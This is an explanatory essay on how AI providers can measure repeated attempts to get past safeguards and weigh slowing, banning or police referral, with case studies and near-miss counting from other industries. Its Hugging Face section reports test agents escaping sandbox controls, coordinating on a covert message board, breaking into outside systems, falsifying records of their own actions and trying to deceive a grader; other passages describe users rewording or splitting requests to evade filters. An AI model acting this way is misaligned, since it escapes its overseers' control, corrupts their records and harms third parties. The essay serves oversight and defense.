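The harms can be measured in any unit, because only their ratio matters. If slowing an innocent user does 1 unit of harm and letting an attack continue does 50, p* is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If banning an innocent user does 100 units of harm, p* is 100 ÷ 150, or about 67%.

A provider cannot use a single flag to decide both when to slow an account and when to ban it. Suppose the flag goes up when an account has a 2% chance of being an attacker's, and the provider bans every flagged account. Of every 100 accounts at that level, 98 belong to innocent users, so the bans do 9,800 units of harm to prevent 100. If the flag goes up only at 67%, the provider does nothing about an account with a 60% chance of being an attacker's. Doing nothing causes 30 units of harm on average, while slowing the account would have caused 0.4.

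The rule accounts for severity through C(miss). The next table adds two more steps, with invented error weights of 10 for suspending an innocent user and 1,000 for reporting one to the police. It compares a fairly mild harm with one a hundred times worse.

| Step | Act above this probability if a miss costs 50 | If a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower service | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| Temporary suspension | 16.7% | 0.2% |
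| Ban | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| Referral to police | 95.2% | 16.7% |

To choose between the two columns, a provider needs to know both the probability of an attack and what the person is trying to obtain. A record that merges pressure with severity is therefore hard to act on.

C(miss) should include only the harm that a step would prevent. If a ban sends most attackers to a new account and prevents only a tenth of the harm, the 5,000 in the table shrinks to 500, and the threshold for a ban rises from 2% to about 17%. Having a milder step available also raises the threshold for harsher ones. Suppose that slowing an attacker prevents 30 of the original 50 units of harm. Banning the account would prevent the other 20 as well, but it would harm an innocent user by 99 units more than slowing would. The threshold for choosing the ban is then 99 ÷ (99 + 20), or about 83%.

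The rule also needs the probability that an account belongs to an attacker, which a cumulative sum of 3 does not provide. A provider could estimate it by reviewing a sample of accounts that reached 3 and counting the real attackers. Wald's test gives an estimate more directly. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, the odds start at 1 to 999, and with the figures used earlier, each high score multiplies them by 30. The probability that account B belongs to an attacker is then 3% after its first request, 47% after its second and 96% after its third. With these probabilities, the provider would slow the account after one request and ban it after three.

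But the nurse who rewords a question about a fatal dose would also reach 96% on the third request. An automatic ban would be a much worse mistake than slowing the nurse down for an hour, and a person who read the three requests would probably understand why the nurse was asking.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI uses different sequences of steps for different kinds of misuse. For suspected cyberattacks through its developer platform, the main response is the temporary suspension described earlier. The suspension seems to last seven days, since OpenAI invites users who need access back before "the 7-day period ends" to contact support. OpenAI also warns that its systems "are still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate security work.

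A business that sends OpenAI safety identifiers gets a review and warnings before any suspension, while one that sends none may lose access for all its users during the review. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI adds a check on each request and may cut off an answer partway through, probably because it has less history to review later.

OpenAI is much quicker to penalise attempts to find child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 it added a warning to ChatGPT that interrupts such attempts, explains the consequences and points the user towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the chat and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, then to account closure or a report to the authorities. A first offence therefore triggers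 three of the nine steps at once.

How much a single flag can justify depends on how often flags are right. On the same day, OpenAI released a new image classifier, which it estimates would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That would make each flag nearly twice as likely to be correct. SafetyKit, an early partner, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children, but that figure does not show how many flags were right. At fal, another partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a third, one flagged case in four led to a ban. If a wrongful ban counts as 100 and a miss as 50, a 72% chance would justify a ban and a 25% chance would not, though a provider could reasonably count a miss here as far worse than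 50. The invideo AI figure also understates how often flags were right if some real violations led to something short of a ban.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a more gradual sequence for talk of violence, which it planned to start introducing within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that when someone's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more careful with information the person could misuse. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting somebody. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. This is a count of the kind described earlier, in this case of ended chats, and it would miss someone who spreads the same talk over several accounts.

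In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a chat in its consumer apps, for rare cases in which a user keeps pushing for harmful or abusive material after the model has tried several times to redirect them. Anthropic presented this mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare to protect. The user could immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message, so the feature would barely slow a determined attacker unless Anthropic also counted the chats ended this way.

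Anthropic also instructed the models not to end a chat when someone might be about to hurt themselves or another person. OpenAI plans to end some chats for a closely related reason. Continuing the chat lets the model try to calm the person down or suggest help, and it may reveal more about what they intend. Ending it keeps the chat from feeding the fixation, but the person may go on planning somewhere the provider cannot see. Neither company has published figures showing which approach works better.

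OpenAI has also added a step between a ban and a police referral, which is to tell someone close to the user. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes the alert, which OpenAI developed with Moonshot, a firm that specialises in countering online violence. OpenAI was working on a similar alert for paused accounts. A parent may know whether a frightening chat was homework, a horror story or a real plan, and mistakenly alerting a parent usually does less damage than mistakenly calling the police.

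### What a reviewer needs besides a count of flags

The harsher steps depend on a person's judgement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for violence in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or a chat, and trained staff then read it alongside the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, treat it as a violation of OpenAI's rules, or pass it on for closer review. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that rates the overall risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

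If the reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. The reviewers' rules also prohibit attempts to circumvent OpenAI's safeguards, so repeatedly trying to get past a filter can be a violation even if every attempt fails.

A reviewer who knew only that account B had three flags could not distinguish it from account A. A more useful file would contain at least the following:

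| Part of the file | What it would show for account B | What it helps the reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 43 requests in an hour, starting with three blocks | whether the person was reacting to the blocks |
| Subjects | one subject throughout | whether the flags belong to one effort or are unrelated |
| Rewordings | 40 versions of the blocked question, side by side | whether the meaning stayed the same as the wording changed |
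| Passes near the threshold | 40 requests at 0.45, with the model's replies | whether the person got any harmful help |
| Linked accounts | for example, an account with the same payment card that the provider banned last month | whether this is a first attempt |

Account B and the nurse both have a score of 0.45, so the reviewer has to read their rewordings, which are probably the best evidence for telling the two apart. A nurse might make the question clearer by adding the patient's weight, the name of the drug and the reason for asking, while an attacker is more likely to obscure the purpose.

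The replies show how the attempt ended. If the model refused all forty rewordings, a warning or slower service might be enough. If it answered the twelfth in full, the provider should investigate the safeguard failure as well as the account. In the file, the provider should also rate the severity of the request separately from how hard the user pushed.

OpenAI is building a similar tool for the police. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's first tool for child-safety investigators will go through long chat logs, identify possible connections, draw up timelines and link each finding to the original material. The links matter because an investigator or reviewer relying on a machine-made summary needs a quick way to check it.

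### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small community in northern British Columbia. She then went to a school and shot six more people dead before killing herself, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). About 25 others were injured.

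OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system flagged her account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to determine whether she had broken its rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

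Van Rootselaar had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it did not catch her. OpenAI found the second account only after the authorities released her name, and then passed it to the police.

O'Leary writes in the letter that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring an account to the police, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

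O'Leary dates the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it may have begun before the attack. The letter does not mention a search of earlier bans for cases the new criteria would cover. Such a search might have led a reviewer to look at the June 2025 account again, if the new criteria were ready in time and OpenAI still had the record.

The case is now in the American courts. By September 2026, survivors and families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the newest 30, saying it had walked away from mediation. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that courts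 in British Columbia should hear them because the shooting involves the province's policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and the witnesses and records are there.

On 21 September, the province announced its own lawsuit, filed in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province claims that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account and that the company's leaders rejected the advice. It also claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded with condolences and promised to keep working with governments and the police.

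The province's claim and O'Leary's letter could both be accurate if reviewers recommended a referral and managers decided that the account fell short of the threshold. The chats might show how close the decision was, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the province, and the public still does not know what Van Rootselaar wrote or how ChatGPT replied.

### What a pressure signal would have changed

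A pressure signal would probably have made little difference to how OpenAI handled the first account. The automated system flagged it and people reviewed it, which is all a good signal could have achieved. A fuller file might have helped the reviewers see a pattern, but they apparently saw enough to ban her. The dispute is over what OpenAI should have done next.

Neither O'Leary's letter nor the allegations that Weichel reports describe Van Rootselaar as trying to trick a filter. Someone who talks openly about violence puts hardly any pressure on a safeguard, much like someone who asks one plain question about a nerve agent. Sorting cases by pressure alone could even have ranked hers below those of people trying jailbreaks for fun. In cases like this, severity has to come first, with pressure as supporting evidence.

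A record of persistence could have helped with the second account. Using another account after a ban for violent content is a reason for a new review, whatever the first few messages contain. If OpenAI had linked the two accounts, the new one would have started with the old one's history instead of a total of zero. But adding up scores can't link accounts, so OpenAI would have had to do that first. Outsiders also can't tell whether she wrote anything on the second account that a reviewer would have noticed.

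The main disagreement is over how to weigh the two possible errors in the threshold rule. A wrongful referral can bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a story or going through a bad week, while a missed one can lead to deaths. If a missed killing is 100 times as bad as a wrongful referral, p* is about 1%, and a provider that referred everyone at that level would be wrong about 99 people in 100. If a missed killing is five times as bad, p* is about 17%. When OpenAI stopped expecting a target, means and timing, it in effect accepted a lower probability, though it has not published a figure and may not use one.

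These costs also depend on what the police can do. C(miss) should include only the deaths that a call would have prevented. A court would have to examine, among other things, British Columbia's claim that one call could have been enough. The police might have found a clear danger and acted on it, or they might have visited an 18-year-old, found nothing they could charge her with, and left.

No classifier produces the probability that the rule requires. A score can estimate whether a message breaks a rule against violent content, but very few of the people who write such messages go on to kill anyone. To judge OpenAI's decision in June 2025, an outsider would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming. A threshold low enough to include Van Rootselaar would have included those people too, and the right decision could depend heavily on whether there were ten of them or ten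 thousand.

### How often companies go to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give a total for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear whether referrals are rising or falling. OpenAI also did not report which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how many users and chats they came from.

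OpenAI says that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. In one, the authorities in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was freed on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

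Those dates put the arrest at around 20 June, so the referral behind it came before the quarter that OpenAI was reporting on. The case still shows what a referral can do. It may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if the accusation is false, an innocent man lost almost two months of his freedom. His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A question can look very different once you see the reply that prompted it, so a file for the police should contain both sides of the chat, as a reviewer's file should.

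Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American child-protection centre, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material once they know of it, so they have much less to decide in each case. An abusive image is also itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation may only suggest that somebody could commit one later.

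Governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data in those six months, while OpenAI made at least 200 referrals in the following three. When the first sign of danger appears in a chat, the police will usually depend on the provider to tell them.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had uncovered a spying campaign in which hackers tried to misuse Claude. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers had split their work into harmless-looking tasks and posed as security testers. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified targeted organisations and worked with the authorities. A pressure signal is much more relevant to a case like this than to Tumbler Ridge, because the attackers were deceiving the safeguards and the pattern across their requests was a large part of the evidence.

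OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including the number of bans, of chats that ChatGPT ended, or of referrals by country. Even those totals would not show how often a referral was justified. To measure that, OpenAI would have to learn from the police what they found and compare it with what its reviewers believed when they decided on the referral.

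## What pressure records add when a safeguard fails

A reviewer judges one account or linked group at a time, but an attacker can put heavy pressure on a safeguard through dozens of accounts that each do too little to attract a review. To notice this, a provider has to add up scores across the whole service. Staff can use the totals to spot signs that someone is studying a safeguard and to decide which incident to handle first. After a failure, the stored scores help them work out what got through.

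### A week in which a filter fails

Suppose a filter blocks requests that score 0.50 or more. On an ordinary day it blocks 100 requests about one dangerous subject, and another 25 pass with scores between 0.40 and 0.49. An attacker spreads 160 attempts over 80 new accounts to find a disguise that gets past the filter. Each account makes only two attempts, so its cumulative sum can't reach the alarm level of 3.

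| Day | What happens | Blocks on the subject | Near misses on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | no attack | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 60 attempts, none of which pass | 160 | 25 |
| 2 | 80 attempts; 30 pass the filter, but the model refuses them | 150 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 attempts; 15 pass, and the first harmful answer comes at 14:10 | 105 | 40 |
| 4 to 6 | 12 other accounts send 30 requests a day with the finished disguise, and all pass | 100 a day | 55 a day |

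If requests arrive independently, a daily count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100. The 160 blocks on day 1 are 60 above average, about six times the typical variation, and they appear more than a day before the first harmful answer.

After day 3 the count of blocks misleadingly returns to 100, as if the attacker had given up, when the attack has succeeded. Near misses stay at more than twice their usual level, so a fall in blocks should reassure the provider only if near misses fall too. Even a fall in both would not be conclusive, because a better-disguised request might score 0.05 and show up in neither count.

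Real traffic is also less regular than this. A news story can lead thousands of people to ask about the same subject on the same day, and a model update can multiply flags overnight. Before treating a rise as an attack, staff would need to compare it with total traffic and check whether any software had changed. An automated search like UK AISI's 660,000 queries would be much easier to spot than 160 attempts.

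On day 7 an outside researcher reports the disguise to the provider, and staff search their records for it. Their log might contain only blocked requests, or it might contain the score, text, time, account and reply for every request.

| Question | Log of blocks | Log of scores |
|---|---|---|
| How many requests used the disguise? | 115 | 250 |
| When did it first work? | unknown | day 3, at 14:10 |
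| When did the attempts stop? | apparently on day 3 | they were still going on day 6 |
| Who used the finished disguise? | unknown | the attacker and 12 other accounts |
| How much got out? | unknown | 74 harmful answers |

Besides the scores, staff need the text of the requests to recognise the disguise, and the replies to find the 74 harmful answers to the 135 requests that passed. With only scores, times and accounts, staff would know that near misses had risen but could not tell the attacker's from other users'. With the text, they can also run old requests through a corrected filter and find variants that nobody has reported.

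During an incident, the same record helps staff rank it against other problems. Suppose that on day 5 they also see 5,000 blocked attempts to make the chatbot swear. The 30 extra near misses a day matter more, because the subject is dangerous, the requests are getting through and new accounts have started sending them. A ranking by number of blocks would put the swearing first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

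In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The pressure in this case came from the agents themselves, and it fell on the controls that kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off its usual misuse filters to measure how well the models could hack. Its technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | What the records showed | What OpenAI did |
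|---|---|---|
| 26 May | agents reached the internet through a shared software server, and an internal team noticed some disallowed access | let testing continue |
| 27 June | an alert led staff to agents that were using the server as a message board | decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | took the server offline, fixed the weakness and resumed tests on 7 July |
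| 8 July | agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board | did not respond until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | agents broke into Hugging Face | did not respond until 19 July |
| 19 July | an alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

The warnings in May, June and early July were all about the same server, but OpenAI did not treat them as one growing problem. Even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A running record for the server would have shown the three warnings together, though someone would still have had to decide that they justified stopping the tests.

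METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how fast the pressure grew. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within hours of the first one on 8 July, about two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. A count of the messages would therefore have given useful warning if anyone had known to keep one.

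OpenAI says that its current monitoring of its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate comes from people who knew what had happened, and it does not show how many other alerts the team would have received that week.

The records also show that agents pushed against the controls mostly when they were stuck. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI also found that one of the models had probed its surroundings increasingly often during training, but it measured this only after the break-in.

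Failed attempts were a large part of the evidence in the Hugging Face attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), but together they gradually opened a way in. A log of only the successful actions would have left out most of these attempts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), analysing the full log with AI tools let staff do in hours what would usually take days.

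Even so, when Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. It found out four days later, when OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored and the two companies compared their records, neither of which was enough alone.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which covered all but a small part of the activity. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different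 logs. Either way, a provider should keep its pressure records where the agents it monitors cannot reach them.

OpenAI now plans to grade such events by severity, with a set response for each level. The triggers will include both failed and successful attempts to get past a boundary. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

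### Industries that count close calls

Oil refineries have counted demands on their safety systems for years. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, responded by asking the industry and its main union to agree on better measures of danger. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010, sorts these measures into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of hazardous material, divided by severity. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, and Tier 4 covers how well a plant keeps up its safety routines.

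Blocked attacks and near misses on an AI service most resemble Tier 3. Keim's presentation for the institute describes that tier as events that moved toward harm but stopped short of it. Examples include a process that goes outside its safe limits and a demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve that has to open. The institute also divides the number of releases by hours worked, so that a large plant does not look worse just because of its size. An AI company could divide attempts by total requests for the same reason.

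The argument for counting demands rests on a simple formula:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the safety system fails on a demand

If a plant's safety system fails once in 100 demands and faces two demands a year, the plant can expect an accident every 50 years. At ten demands a year, it can expect one every ten years. Over the next three years at that higher rate, the plant would have a 74% chance of no accident, so its accident record would probably look unchanged, but its count of demands would be about thirty instead of about six.

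The evidence that such counts predict accidents is less clear. The Texas City explosion supports the idea, because CSB investigators found that most earlier start-ups of the same unit had also gone outside normal limits and that BP had not investigated them as near misses. Keim also cites an independent panel's conclusion that good personal-injury figures don't show that a process is safe. But investigators examined Texas City because of the explosion, and other plants may have had just as many start-ups outside normal limits without an accident.

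A fair test would compare many plants over time, but this is hard because serious accidents are rare. Suppose ten plants face two demands a year each and ten others face ten each, with the failure rate above. After five years, we would expect one accident in the first group and five in the second. Even if demands made no difference, at least five of six accidents would fall in the second group about 11% of the time.

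The formula also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same. That is reasonable for a relief valve that engineers maintain, but attackers can learn from each block, so a count of demands can understate the danger on an AI service.

Aviation depends more on people's willingness to speak up. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of close calls from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs. If people report 10% of 1,000 close calls one year and 20% of 800 the next, reports rise from 100 to 160, and flying looks more dangerous although it has become safer.

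An AI service can record its scores automatically, which removes much of this problem inside the company, but the problem returns when the company has to report the scores to somebody else. A company can also change its figures without meaning to mislead anyone. If the filter in the invented week blocked requests at 0.40 instead of 0.50, blocks on an ordinary day would rise from 100 to 125 even if people sent the same requests.

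### What companies have to disclose

The main disclosure rules for advanced AI cover serious harm and a few kinds of dangerous failure. They do not require companies to report failed attacks as such.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident:

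- death or injury that results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or from their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

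Only the last can apply before anyone suffers harm. It covers what a model does, not what a user tries, and excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automated grader in a test that wasn't designed to bring out deception, so whether the law covered their conduct would depend largely on how much catastrophic risk it showed.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, covers general-purpose AI models that could pose risks on a large scale. Signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when they learn of their model's involvement:

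| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| a death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The code does mention near misses, defined as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company must include data on them only if it has found a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident. It can leave this data out of its first report, although the final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

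The invented week would therefore probably trigger no report under either set of rules, unless someone used one of the 74 harmful answers to cause serious harm. If that happened months later, the European authorities could ask about the near misses, and the company could answer only if it had kept records of them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that providers need to track early signs of an incident before anything serious happens, because those signs are often scattered and easily lost.

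The rules have gaps for actual breaches too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Much of what the public learns about attempted attacks comes from cases companies choose to describe, such as the distillation campaigns against Claude. These cases do not show whether attacks in general are rising. One disclosure can also prompt others. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

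Regular reports would make trends easier to see. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026 and, as Rijo reports, will include anonymised examples, new safety measures and unspecified "relevant data". California's emergency office must also produce a yearly summary from January 2027, according to the law as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The summary will cover only critical safety incidents, in anonymised, combined form, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

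The American Petroleum Institute similarly considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each plant. Attempt counts from two AI companies would be at least as hard to compare as Tier 3 and 4 figures from two plants, since each company chooses its own classifier and threshold. A regulator could still learn something by tracking one company's count over time, if the company also reported its total traffic and every change to the filter.

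## False alarms, reviewers' time and privacy

Any count of attempted attacks includes some false alarms. On a large service, the people wrongly flagged can outnumber the attackers many times over, even if the detector rarely misclassifies an account.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to attackers. A detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 attackers and 9,999 innocent users:

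share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,999) = 8.3%

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users, but there are so many of them that eleven of every twelve flags are still wrong. At ten minutes per account, reviewing every flag takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A provider that repeated the check every month would need a dozen reviewers.

| | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Hours of review |
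|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 1,817 |
| It catches every attacker | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9.1% | 1,833 |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 317 |
| Only 100 accounts belong to attackers | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,682 |

Cutting false flags to a tenth changes the reviewers' work far more than catching the last 100 attackers, which barely affects it. The bottom row is harder to plan for because a provider can count only the attackers it catches, so it cannot easily find out how rare they are.

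### What a ranking adds

If the provider has only a list of flagged accounts, reviewers have no basis for choosing which to read first. In 333 hours they could review 2,000 of the 10,899 accounts and would find about 165 of the 900 attackers on the list. A graded score lets them start with the highest-scoring accounts. If the score placed 700 of those attackers among the first 2,000 accounts, reviewers would find 700 in the same time. If it ranked accounts no better than chance, they would still find about 165. A ranking also can't help reviewers find the 100 attackers that the detector never flagged.

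Security teams at ordinary companies have the same problem with network alerts. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored alerts on five signs, including how severe the alert was, how many others the same computer set off around that time, and how many kinds there were. They tested the combined score on each of eight collections of alerts, using weights chosen from the other seven.

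In one collection, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. The top tenth of the ranked queue held 43 of those 44, compared with about 29 when the researchers ranked by severity alone. Even so, about 95% of the alerts in that top tenth were false.

The number of alerts from one computer, the closest match to persistence, was a poor guide in the same collection. Its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 depending on the time window, and an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The number of different kinds of alert was a better guide, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.96. One likely reason is that a misconfigured program can set off the same alert thousands of times, while a real attack tends to involve several different steps. An AI provider might similarly learn more from an account that shows disguise, rewording and a link to an earlier ban than from one with only a high alert count.

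The best results also depended on letting the score use alerts that came after the one it was ranking. With only earlier alerts, its average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, little better than the 0.72 for severity alone. A provider could wait half an hour before ranking, but account B's whole attempt took only an hour. Seven of the eight collections came from test networks, mostly with simulated users, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

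### What false alarms do to reviewers

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million network alerts from one working security centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about one in 10,000 was related to a successful attack. Reviewing even 24,000 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy 500 people working eight-hour days.

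Few of these alerts were simply mistakes. About 49% had correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate business explanation, and 27% were attacks that failed. A team looking for break-ins would want to filter out the failed attacks, but a pressure signal is meant to count them. Reading them one by one also takes a lot of time. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules cause significantly more work if they do not separate failed attacks from successful ones or do not limit repeated alerts. A provider should therefore send reviewers one case covering account B's forty near misses instead of forty separate alerts.

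Reviewers who get too many poor alerts take shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists blanket rules that silence whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity, and too much trust in the severity scores that tools assign. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Tired reviewers could easily trust a pressure score too much as well.

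Surveys suggest that many alerts go uninvestigated, though the companies behind the surveys sell AI tools for handling alerts. CIO Dive reports that North American firms in a 2026 survey received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes another survey, in which teams left a smaller share, 28%, uninvestigated, but 60% of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident.

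The effect on individual judgement is less clear. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers, many of them students, each judged 50 simulated alerts about logins from distant cities. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took about 40% longer. Both groups caught roughly the same share of real attacks, but the median share of escalated alerts that were real was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second.

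The base rate again explains most of that fall. If the second group had judged each kind of alert as well as the first, about 39% of its escalations would have been right, and its actual average was 42%. So the false alarms slowed people down without clearly making their judgement worse. However, the task lasted less than an hour, so it is weak evidence of how people would perform after months of such work. In an earlier study cited in the paper, people did miss more real attacks when 99% of alerts were false.

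### Who looks like an attacker

Some people produce the signs of an attack in the course of ordinary life or work.

| Who | What the record might show | What could clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | many blocked requests about software flaws | a contract to test the system |
| Biologist | repeated questions about one dangerous organism | a laboratory or university post |
| Novelist | a violent scene, reworked thirty times | the rest of the manuscript |
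| Person in distress | the same question about an overdose, night after night | the whole conversation, which may call for help and not a penalty |
| Someone writing in a second language | several rewordings within minutes of a refusal | wording that gets clearer each time |
| Faulty software | identical requests a few seconds apart | exact copies at regular intervals |

A provider could recognise the faulty software by checking for exact copies, without reading any chats. To recognise anyone else, it would need to read their chats or know who they are.

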